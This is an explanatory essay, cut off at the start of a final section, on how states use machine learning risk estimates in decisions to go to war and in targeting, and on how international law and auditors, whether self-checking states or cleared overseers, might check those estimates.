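# Auditing the machine learning risk estimates that states use to decide on military force

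## What these risk estimates are and which decisions they feed

Armed forces and intelligence services use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past data, to help them judge threats and choose targets. A risk estimate is a score, probability or ranked recommendation that a machine learning system gives officials about a threat, a target or the effects of force. It may be the probability that one state will attack another, a score for how unstable a country looks, or a list of buildings ranked by apparent military value. Officials still make the decision, but they may base it on an estimate that they cannot work out for themselves, from a system whose details are often secret. Lawyers, officers and researchers disagree about what checks are needed before officials rely on an estimate, and about who should carry them out.

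States make two different decisions about force: whether to use it against or inside another state (the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*), and how to use it once fighting has begun (the conduct of hostilities, or *jus in bello*). Separate bodies of law govern these decisions, and what the public knows about AI in targeting is a poor guide to AI's role in decisions to go to war.

### From raw data to a minister

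A defence minister's morning briefing might contain the line "attack within 30 days: 90%". This example is invented, but every stage in producing such a line has a real counterpart.

Forecasters feed their models figures on crime, public health, labour strikes, weather and the economy, along with social media posts and satellite images, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). ACLED, an American non-profit organisation, pays about 150 researchers around the world to log riots, crackdowns and military attacks. An intelligence agency would add data that only it has, such as intercepted messages between commanders.

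Developers then turn the data into a forecast. Older military software followed fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft's range, which a program can calculate from fuel and speed with a simple formula. Nobody has such a formula for invasions, so developers train a model on past cases. They assemble a large table with, say, one row for each pair of rival states in each month since 1990. The columns hold indicators (troops near the border, recalled diplomats, recent clashes), and a final column records whether an attack followed within 30 days. A training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings until the model gives high scores to rows that ended in an attack and low scores to the rest. Developers hold some rows back to test whether the model also does well on cases it wasn't trained on.

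When this month's row of data comes in, the model returns a score that depends on how closely the row resembles past rows that were followed by an attack. A score of 90% should mean that an attack follows about nine times in ten when the model gives that score, but someone has to check whether this is true in practice.

The model has found a correlation. Suppose that armies moved field hospitals to the border before most past invasions. The model will reasonably treat field hospitals as a warning sign, but they do not cause invasions. A general might also move them for a large exercise or to frighten a neighbour. If the usual reason for the move changes, the pattern may no longer hold, and the score will not show this. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, similarly told The Economist that the available data often miss a crisis's real triggers, and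 that growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people perceive it.

ACLED's chief data scientist told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, and *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) likewise reports that patterns in time and place predict conflict better than other factors. These patterns help with forecasts for a region already at war, but much less with predicting a surprise attack by a state that has been at peace for decades. Scognamillo's team finds that even the better public models are useful only where conflict has already begun.

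The table of past cases has another gap, which matters for the law. It records what followed, but not what would have followed had the threatened state negotiated, mobilised or struck first. Some newer techniques allow limited conclusions about causes, as *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) acknowledges, but a plain forecast of attack does not predict what any particular response would achieve.

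Some percentages have no table of comparable cases behind them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text by predicting likely sequences of words. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), they will probably be right most of the time, but not always. If such a model writes "90%", that figure is also predicted text. It may still be a good forecast, but an outsider has little to judge it by except the model's record on earlier questions.

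A score becomes an alarm only when someone sets a threshold. If five of twenty past crises ended in an attack, a model with an 80% threshold might flag four crises, three of them correctly. That leaves one false positive (an alarm with no attack) and two false negatives (attacks without an alarm). With a 50% threshold, the model might flag eleven crises, catching all five attacks but raising six false alarms. Unless the model separates the two groups perfectly, moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, and because attacks are rare, even a good model's alarms may be mostly false. Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse, which is a political judgement, though a software engineer may end up making it by default.

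The time window matters too. Balakrishnan and colleagues, writing for an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, sort existing models by how far ahead they look:

- Scores of a country's political instability reach years ahead. An analyst may wonder what they add, since few policymakers need a model to tell them that Niger is less stable than Denmark.
- Forecasts of how an expected event will turn out, such as an election, work over weeks or months.
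- Predictions of where events will happen, troop movements included, often cover a week or less, and only for closely watched places such as Ukraine or the Taiwan Strait.

A 30-day warning of an attack between states does not fit neatly among these. In April 2025 the same study found no system that could consistently and accurately predict geopolitical flashpoints, partly because such events are rare and may depend on one leader's impulse.

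So the score should go to an analyst before it goes to anyone senior. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to treat outputs as data points to compare with other evidence. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods. The European Union's early-warning toolset already combines data-driven forecasts with intelligence assessments and political priorities, according to the EU's own research institute, EUISS (2024). The analyst looks for innocent explanations and writes a judgement, which an adviser then shortens. The version that reaches the minister may no longer mention the threshold, the gaps in the data or the definition of "attack".

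At The Economist's request, RAND, an American research organisation, used its new forecasting system to estimate the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The system's estimate was 20%. RAND used no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted the inputs and outputs, although such vetting is customary for government clients. If the 20% is passed on without these caveats, readers can't tell from the figure that they apply.

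The minister may also disregard the estimate. *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* (O'Neill, 2026) argues that on Iran the failure at each stage lay in the president's decisions, not in the intelligence agencies' analysis. If that is right, checking only the estimate's quality would have found little wrong.

### The law on going to war

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. According to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN, there are two explicit exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the defending state to report its measures to the Security Council immediately.

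*Armed attack* is a legal category, narrower than hostility or even violence. TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*, from the research arm of Turkey's state broadcaster, gives invasion, bombardment and blockade as examples, taken from a 1974 General Assembly resolution on aggression. A forecasting dataset may count a border skirmish or a cyber operation as an "attack" when a lawyer would not, so the minister's 90% could be accurate about an event that gives no right to use force.

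*Imminence* matters here because the hypothetical attack has not happened yet. Many states hold that they may use force before they are attacked, although the Charter's wording does not mention this. The classic formula, from a dispute over the steamer *Caroline*, burned in 1837, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law?* divides imminence into two parts: clear evidence that the other state intends to attack, and a narrow period in which the defender must act to avoid the attack.

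The 90% does not directly measure either part. A resemblance to past crises is not evidence of what this government has decided, and thirty days is a long time if there must be no moment for deliberation. It looks shorter under the "last window" reading, which allows the defender to act at the last point when action would still work. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association mentions that reading in the IBA's *Airstrikes on Iran*, but insists that the conditions of imminence are strict. To satisfy the "last window" reading, the minister would need a different estimate, of when defence would stop being possible.

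*Necessity* means that no peaceful alternative would do. *Proportionality*, in this body of law, limits the defender to the force needed to stop or avert the attack. The missing half of the table of past cases matters again here, because even a good forecast that an attack is likely does not show that talks would fail or that bombing would succeed.

These distinctions shaped how lawyers argued over the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the United States faced an imminent threat, since an Israeli attack on Iran was coming and Iranian forces would probably retaliate against American bases. That argument depends on two linked forecasts. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that there was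 no imminent Iranian attack even on the broadest understanding of the term. By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends Israeli action against Iran as a lawful response to an imminent attack. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, observes that few provisions are as settled in principle and as contested in application as Article 51. A probability estimate will not settle how Article 51 applies, but it may make one side's case seem more precise.

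### The law on choosing targets

Once fighting has begun, international humanitarian law applies to both sides, regardless of which side was justified in starting it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) traces the law's rules on attack to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and to customary law. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the core rules bind it as customary law.

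*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The term has a different meaning in the law on going to war. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

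*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how these estimates inform a decision to strike. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby residents, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to civilian surroundings. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The weapon now available has a larger blast radius, and the system revises its damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

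The confidence level bears on distinction, the damage estimate on proportionality, and the choice of weapon on precautions. But nothing on the screen tells the commander how many civilian deaths this particular target is worth. The same holds across both bodies of law:

| Legal question | Estimate that bears on it | What remains for people to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Going to war: armed attack | Detection of an attack and of its author | Whether the event is grave enough to count |
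| Going to war: imminence | Probability of attack within a set period | Whether the adversary means to strike, and whether waiting would still leave a defence |
| Going to war: necessity | Forecast of the reaction to talks, sanctions or mobilisation | Whether peaceful means are exhausted |
| Going to war: proportionality | Simulated effects of a campaign, including escalation | How much force defence requires |
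| Targeting: distinction | Score or label for a person or building | Whether this is a lawful target now |
| Targeting: proportionality | Expected civilian deaths and damage | Whether the harm is excessive for the advantage |
| Targeting: precautions | Ranked weapons, routes and timings | Whether anyone has done all that is feasible to verify and to spare civilians |

The consequences of errors differ as well. In targeting, a false positive can put a family's home on a strike list, and a false negative leaves an enemy position intact. In the resort to force, a false positive can lead to a war that the other side had not planned, and a false negative leaves a country unprepared for war.

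### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All the systems described so far are decision-support systems, software that informs a human decision on force but does not release a weapon itself. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

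The line between supporting a human decision and replacing it is harder to draw in practice than in theory. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the same hardware fires by itself. A decision-support system can also end up making the decision in effect, without any change of mode, if its operators approve recommendations so fast that their approval is a formality. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against one's own evidence, makes this more likely. Nadibaidze and colleagues therefore warn against taking the word "support" at face value.

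International debate has nonetheless centred on autonomous weapons, and for years the main forum was a UN group of government experts set up to discuss them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, offer several reasons. People associate the harm with the moment a weapon fires and not with the analysis that comes before. Software that advises leaders looks innocuous and also has civilian uses. Deliberations about war are secret, and governments do not want outsiders regulating them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out a similar gap in American policy, where the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. They attribute this to a mistaken presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact. Attention has begun to shift, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI with a specific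 focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

### What is publicly known about current use

Militaries use machine learning heavily in targeting, and this use is fairly well documented. The best-known system is Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting and command software, supplied by Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces its spread. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022 a team of 20 was using it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, held licences. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24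 hours. Ukraine has a system named Delta, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

This record concerns how to fight and contains little evidence about decisions to start fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems are mainly used to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They do not assess whether more and faster strikes bring victory.

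There is little public evidence on how risk estimates affect decisions to resort to force, and the sources cited here do not show that a minister has ordered an attack because of one. Erskine and Miller state that AI contributes indirectly, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence. They expect it to play a more direct role soon and call this inevitable, but concede that it remains speculative. The Economist lists the Dutch foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service as users of forecasting systems, and a system being developed at the German armed forces' university in Munich will serve the defence ministry.

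Two examples are often cited, but neither is strong evidence that such estimates inform decisions to go to war. Anshu Roy, the founder of the American company Rhombus Power, says that its software warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead (The National, *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?*, 2023), but he is describing his own company's product. The US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, but American forces were already at war there. The record may be thin because leaders rarely rely on such estimates or only because governments keep the practice secret, and outsiders cannot tell which. Scholars nevertheless anticipated the legal problem early, among them Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray in a 2019 article on machine learning and the use of force.

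### What an audit is

An audit is a structured examination of a system, its data and its use, carried out by someone who neither built the system nor depends on it. A developer's own tests, however thorough, are not an audit, and neither is a commander's approval of a strike. An auditor can examine the system at three points and finds different things at each.

Before deployment, the auditor can ask which past cases the model learned from, how well it did on cases it had not seen, and who set the threshold and why. The closest requirement in existing treaty law is the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. The state reviews itself, so this is not yet an audit. The scope of the review is also uncertain. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it covers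 decision-support systems that influence how forces use weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not addressed the matter systematically. A model that forecasts an invasion is even harder to fit under Article 36, because it is neither a weapon nor a way of fighting.

While a system is in use, the auditor examines its operators as closely as its software. Conditions change and adversaries learn to plant false signals, so a model that passed its tests in spring may be unreliable by autumn. The auditor also needs to know how often operators reject recommendations. If they accept 99 in every 100, the system may be excellent or the operators may have stopped checking, and the auditor cannot determine which from the acceptance rate alone.

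After harm occurs, an auditor has to establish which version of the system was running and on what data, what the screen showed, who saw it, how long they had, and whether anyone objected. Blanchard and Bruun expect decision-support systems to make this difficult, because an output early in the targeting process can influence every later step without its influence being obvious in the final order. The auditor can answer these questions only if someone decided to keep the records before the harm occurred.

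## The view that existing international law already requires states to check themselves

On one view, officials do not need a new treaty requiring them to check a risk estimate, because the existing law on force applies whatever tools they use. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) gave this view its first sustained treatment in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, published in November 2018 in a journal volume dated 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) described that article as probably the first project on AI's role in the resort to force.

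The three international lawyers are cautious about claiming that the law requires the precautions they recommend. They acknowledge that some readers will see these precautions as legal duties and others as policy. Their firmest legal claim is that a state is responsible for its algorithms, as it is for its soldiers and officials. A state also owes due diligence, which means taking care before and while it relies on a system. Whether it has met this duty depends on its process, not the outcome.

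### Four ways a model could draw a state into war

The minister's 90% warning fits the article's first scenario, in which a model informs a decision about self-defence. Deeks and colleagues would have the model estimate harm as well as the chance of attack. A government could then compare the damage it would suffer by waiting, the damage it would cause by striking when no attack was coming, and the damage the enemy would do in return. They doubt that leaders weigh false positives and false negatives before a war, as health officials routinely do. They also recognise that the forecast may fail. Their example of mere posturing is Iraq's troop movements towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s, although an earlier build-up on that border ended in the invasion of August 1990.

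The article's next scenario is a cyberattack, which leaves less time to respond, so the first response is automated. As far as the authors knew in 2018, most cyber defences were purely protective, for example cutting a network off from the outside. A state could also program its systems to hit back. Its programmers would have to decide in advance how to recognise an armed attack, what response the law allows to anything less, and how to keep that response necessary and proportionate. If two states both had such systems, they could be in an armed conflict before either government knew it. The authors compare this to the 2010 stock market crash, when automatic trading systems reacted to one another.

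Models could also help a state judge whether force is necessary and how much is proportionate. One model might estimate whether anything short of force would stop an attack, and another might estimate what a given strike would achieve. Together, their estimates might support hitting a command centre rather than a missile site. Militaries already estimate civilian damage from single strikes, but proportionality in the resort to force requires weighing the overall harm to the other state against the aims of the defence. Deeks and colleagues think it may be only a matter of time before models can help with this broader assessment.

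Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, is more doubtful, partly because lawyers disagree about what to measure. Some compare the response with the size of the attack, but most compare it with the purpose of stopping the attack, which is harder to quantify.

In the last scenario, an attacker manipulates the victim's model. The attacker takes over computers that run a third country's critical infrastructure and launches the attack from them. It adds forged videos, fake communications between commanders and large numbers of automated social media accounts, all of which may feed the victim's model. The risk score rises, the victim strikes the third country, and that country feels compelled to strike back. Armies have long attacked under a false flag, but here the attacker can tailor the deception to a known piece of software. The article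 leaves open whether a victim may fire at a server farm abroad when it cannot tell who controls the attacking program.

### The safeguards

Deeks and colleagues first ask whether an algorithm can detect or predict attacks at all. Detecting a live cyberattack seems feasible to them because such attacks leave patterns in network traffic. Predicting a conventional attack seems much harder, and they suggest that states may have to wait where there are too few past cases for an algorithm to learn from.

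If a state does go ahead, its officials must know where the model works, how accurate it is and what it can't do. A model trained on land disputes between neighbours may be of little use for assessing a naval blockade, and an adviser who has seen only the score can't know this.

The state might also set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. The article gives no figures and leaves open whether a model should match human analysts or beat them. It matters that officials set these rates in advance because, after an alarm, those who already favour a strike can argue that its level of certainty is high enough, whatever that level is.

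Developers should work closely with international lawyers during the design. Coders rarely have legal training, and they would have to turn contested rules into code, which some critics think is impossible. *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) develops the idea for wartime decisions, where the aim would be predictions that take account of the law and that lawyers and operators can act on. Deeks adds that the attempt may lead militaries to re-examine how they do the same analysis without machines.

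Deeks and colleagues, using the example of a 90% estimate, say that a model should give a leader its evidence as well as the number. This evidence could include satellite images of troop movements, signs of stockpiling and the other state's behaviour in similar crises. Leaders could then add what they know and ask what is missing. Roscini agrees that the percentage alone would not be enough and that the system must at least indicate its grounds.

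This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. A neural network, a common type of model, learns for itself how much weight to give each input, and often even its developers cannot see those weights. If the system displays satellite images, the minister can check the images but not whether they produced the score. The paper accepts that a model with very many inputs is difficult to explain, and suggests that research on explainable AI may help.

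Automated responses need the tightest limits. A system that responds to an attack should use the smallest effect that stops it, alert people, and wait until someone can evaluate the situation. Political and military leaders should decide on anything further. The article distinguishes between predicting every step a system will take, which may be impossible with machine learning, and being confident that every step will be lawful. It suggests that such confidence could be enough for narrow defensive measures, which is one reason it argues for keeping them minimal.

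The article also suggests writing the code to give priority to intelligence sources with a good record, and training officials to resist automation bias. Officials will be strongly tempted to defer to a warning of attack, because overruling one that turns out to be correct may leave the country undefended.

### How a small bias can grow

These safeguards mostly concern one model at a time, but governments are likely to link several. Deeks and colleagues worry about a cascade, in which a small bias in one model's output becomes part of the next model's input, and so on.

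In an invented example, one model rates how hostile a rival's broadcasts are, a second uses that rating to estimate the chance of attack, and a third uses the estimate to rank the possible responses. If bias at each stage pushes the result up by 10%, the combined effect is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, so a figure that should have been 60% comes out at about 80%. Real errors will not multiply so neatly, and some will cancel out, but errors with a common source, such as a shared assumption that this rival is aggressive, will tend to push the result in the same direction.

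The paper describes such shared assumptions as likely. A state reluctant to use force would choose different historical training examples from a state more willing to use it, and either may build mistaken beliefs about its rivals into its model.

The cascade makes the last human decision less of a safeguard than it seems, because the minister chooses from a list that the earlier models have already shaped. A reviewer who tested each model separately, with a tolerance of 10%, would pass all three. Only a test of the whole chain, from the broadcasts to the ranked options, would reveal the problem.

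### A state answers for its algorithms

Deeks and colleagues argue that a government cannot escape responsibility for what its algorithm does by claiming that nobody could have foreseen it. The state deployed the algorithm to perform a task, so it is responsible for the result as it would be for the acts of a human agent, including one who exceeded instructions. If handing a task to software removed responsibility, any state could avoid the law by automating. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) bases the same conclusion on the first of the UN's 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits.

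*State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) observes that writing on state responsibility, like the wider debate, focuses on autonomous weapons. A strike is easier to attribute to a state when the system only supports the decision than when the weapon is autonomous, because an official ordered the strike and officials' acts are the state's acts.

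According to Deeks and colleagues, due diligence also requires a state to test a use-of-force algorithm, assess its likely impact before deployment and oversee it in use. The state must know the algorithm's operating limits, how accurate it is, and whether it makes decisions or only informs them. Afterwards, officials should be able to explain how the process worked and why the state acted. Deeks and colleagues see an advantage over human judgement here, since a record of how a model weighted its inputs may explain more than an official's appeal to "experience" or "intuition".

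The paper cites no treaty article or judgment that spells out these steps for algorithms. It derives them from general duties of care, and a government could accept those duties but dispute every step, claiming that a single test was enough to meet them.

According to a footnote in the article, an algorithm may "get it wrong" without making the state legally responsible, just as a human may, because due diligence concerns process. But if a state is as responsible for its algorithm's acts as for its own, it is unclear why careful testing should excuse an attack on a country that had done nothing.

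### Does a reasonable mistake excuse an unlawful attack?

In one kind of error, the machine does something that nobody intended, as when a drone misidentifies a face and kills a civilian abroad. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, uses this example to ask whether a state can break the UN Charter's ban on force without meaning to. Buchan concludes from state practice that it can, although most commentators think the state must intend to use force against the victim state. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) adds that opaque systems can make it impossible to establish what anyone intended, which is a practical reason to look at effects.

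The minister's case is different because a government that bombs a neighbour based on a wrong estimate intends to use force. It is mistaken about its justification, since no attack was coming.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) probably came closest to this question in the *Oil Platforms* case, which Iran brought against the United States. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) describes the dispute, which was over US Navy attacks on three Iranian offshore oil complexes in October 1987 and April 1988. The April attacks came after an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine that damaged the ship and injured ten sailors. American, Belgian and Dutch crews then found mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock, and the United States told the Security Council that it had conclusive evidence that they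 had recently been made in Iran.

The ICJ (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States and found the evidence that Iran had laid this mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war and both were laying mines, so Iran's other minelaying did not prove that it had laid this one. This reasoning makes it harder to defend a strike with a risk estimate, because such an estimate is largely evidence of a pattern.

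The United States also asked the Court to allow some discretion for its good-faith judgement that the attacks were necessary. The Court refused, because the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". Roscini finds it hard to reconcile this standard with decisions based on systems whose reasoning nobody can review.

The judgment leaves open what "objective" means. It may mean that a state is in the wrong whenever the facts turn out differently from what it believed, or that the test is what a reasonable government would have concluded from the information it had. The Court ruled out good faith alone as a defence, but did not have to decide whether a state that was careful and still wrong has broken the law. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, cites the judgment and notes that mistaken acts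 may still be unlawful uses of force.

State practice on mistaken attacks is mixed. In July 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an attacking aircraft, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) finds state practice on mistake inconsistent and a customary rule "emerging" at best. It finds the law clearer in the conduct of hostilities, where an honest and reasonable mistake would exclude responsibility, but *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes the effect of mistakes as unclear there too.

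There is a good argument for allowing some mistakes. Anyone who accepts self-defence against an imminent attack accepts acting on a forecast, and even a sound forecast is sometimes wrong. If the law judged only by hindsight, two governments could act alike, on the same evidence and with the same care, and only one would be an aggressor. But a country bombed by mistake is innocent however careful the attacker was, and it suffers the harm. Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed a compromise, in which an honest and reasonable mistake might excuse an on-the-spot reaction when there is no time to deliberate.

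On that approach, a 30-day warning would do little to excuse the minister, who would have time to question analysts, look for innocent explanations and try diplomacy, and would have to explain any failure to do so. Roscini also thinks that AI could raise the standard of due diligence, because it gives decision-makers more information. A state that had a good model and ignored its known weaknesses might therefore be in a weaker legal position than one with no model.

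The excuse fits better in automated defence, where a response may take less than a second, but the state chose to build a system that leaves no time for judgement. If it also followed the advice to set an acceptable error rate, it accepted beforehand that some of its alarms would be false, and would struggle to present one as an unforeseeable accident. Similarly, the UN's 2001 articles deny the excuse of *force majeure*, which covers events beyond a state's control, to a state that assumed the risk.

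So the footnote in Deeks and colleagues is probably too generous if it means that good process always excuses a mistaken attack. Careful testing may help show that a mistake was reasonable, but it is unsettled whether a reasonable mistake excuses the attack, and *Oil Platforms* makes it risky for a government to rely on that defense.

### Do weapons reviews cover decision-support systems?

If the Red Cross is right that weapons reviews under Article 36 also cover decision-support systems, a written treaty rule would give the duty to test a firmer basis.

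One reason to review these systems is that they can change how an army fights. If an army goes from choosing 10 targets a day to choosing 1,000 because software ranks them, it has arguably changed its method of warfare, even though the bombs are the same. The boundary between these systems and autonomous weapons is also blurred, so an army that reviewed only autonomous weapons could avoid a review by adding a button for human approval.

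The argument against this view starts with the treaty's wording, "weapon, means or method of warfare". Maps, radar screens and intelligence databases all influence how forces use weapons, but lawyers do not normally treat each new one as a weapon. Reviewers also assess whether forces could lawfully use the item itself, but a list of suggested targets does harm only through a person, and the rules on targeting already bind that person. Developers may also update software every few weeks, and a full legal review of each update would be slow.

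The argument from function seems stronger for targeting systems, because the software shapes thousands of attacks in a way that a map does not. An army could deal with frequent updates by reviewing only those that change how the system ranks targets or how operators use it. The argument from function does not cover a model used only to warn ministers of an invasion. Even for targeting systems, passing a review would mean little without a standard for accuracy, and Article 36 does not set one.

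The names states give these systems will influence whether they are reviewed. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military Domain* (2025), published by the Dutch research institute HCSS, describes how states introduced terms such as "expanded imminence" after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to try to reshape the law on the use of force. The term "decision support" could work in a similar way if a ministry uses it to place a system outside the review.

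### The state as its own auditor

Under this view, the same state builds or buys the model, sets the acceptable error rate, chooses the lawyers, runs the tests, interprets the law and decides whether it has been diligent. This is not a proper audit, because everyone involved depends on the government whose decision is in question. The incentives are worst just before a war, when officials who want to act have reason to accept a high risk estimate and little reason to look for its flaws. Secrecy then hides the result, a problem Deeks later called the double black box.

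Deeks and colleagues could reply that others also judge a state's conduct. The state must report self-defence to the Security Council, and in some cases another state can sue it. Allies, other governments and its own public will ask for reasons, and they will not accept, in the article's words, "We went to war because the computer told us to". Disclosure can also help the state. Deeks and colleagues believe that Israel persuaded other states that its strike on the al Kibar facility in Syria was legitimate partly by disclosing the information behind it.

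The reply is only partly convincing. A permanent member can veto Security Council action, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. In *Oil Platforms*, the court had jurisdiction through a 1955 treaty on commerce, and it gave judgment 15 years after the last attack. It rejected the American claim of self-defence but awarded Iran nothing, because it found no breach of the treaty's guarantee of free commerce between the two countries. Governments also choose what evidence to disclose, and they are more likely to disclose evidence that supports them.

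The article's better answer is the duty to be able to explain. A state that takes this duty seriously must keep its test results, its chosen error rates and a record of who saw which model outputs, all of which an independent examiner could later use. The article identifies much of what an examiner should ask for, but it doesn't propose giving anyone outside the government the power to demand it.

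## The view that cleared overseers should check on the public's behalf

A government that keeps full records of its risk estimates will still hide them from the public, because they could reveal its sources and weaknesses to an enemy. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks accepts that much of the American government's work on military and intelligence AI must stay secret, and asks who could check it on the public's behalf. Many of her candidates are cleared overseers, meaning people or bodies outside the chain of command with legal access to secret material, such as inspectors general and intelligence committees. Deeks writes about military and intelligence AI in general, but her argument applies directly to a warning that an attack is coming.

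### Secrecy outside, opacity inside

The outer black box is secrecy, which also keeps information from people with clearances. A Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets cannot read about a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere, as Deeks explains in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview that shares its title with her book. The inner box is the AI, whose workings even its programmers generally cannot see, as Deeks writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, her summary of the book.

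Citizens would not know that the minister had an estimate putting the chance of attack within 30 days at 90%. A legislator with the right clearance could at least question the analyst who wrote an ordinary intelligence assessment, but the analyst may not be able to answer questions about a model's score.

Some of Deeks's colleagues doubt that this is new. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned whether a generally accurate AI system is fundamentally different from the secret techniques that agencies already use. Alan Rozenshtein, who conducted the podcast interview, pointed out that people also give false reasons for their decisions, often without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning a Treasury secretary until it gets closer to the truth, which may be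 harder with a machine.

She is probably right about questioning, but an examiner can test a model in ways that nobody can test a general's intuition. For example, the examiner could delete the field hospitals from this month's data, run the model again and see how far the score falls. So the inner box is less opaque than the metaphor suggests, at least for an overseer with access to the system and staff who can run it.

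### Four values to preserve

Deeks wants to preserve four "public law values": legality, effectiveness (which she also calls competence), accountability and reason-giving. She chose procedural values because people who disagree about whether to use AI to interfere in a foreign election may still agree that officials should act lawfully and explain themselves.

*Losing public law values*, a book excerpt from the Miller Center, describes how AI threatens these values. Legality is hard to check because lawyers can't easily find out which factors an algorithm weighs, or whether a contractor obtained the algorithm's training data lawfully. If a treaty or statute assumes that a human will make a judgement, lawyers may not know whether the law lets a machine make it. Effectiveness suffers when few people can tell whether a tool suits its purpose. Many officials freely admitted to staff of the National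 Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

Deeks predicts "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard to learn which agency carried out a drone strike. If a false warning led to a war, the blame might lie with the contractor that trained the model, the engineer who set its threshold, the analyst who reported the score or the leader who acted on it. International law may hold the state responsible, but voters would still not know whom to dismiss. Volvo avoids this difficulty with its self-driving cars by accepting responsibility for accidents in advance, but Deeks says few others have done so.

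The last value, giving reasons, suffers because a score alone does not explain why the country needed to use force.

### What each overseer could ask

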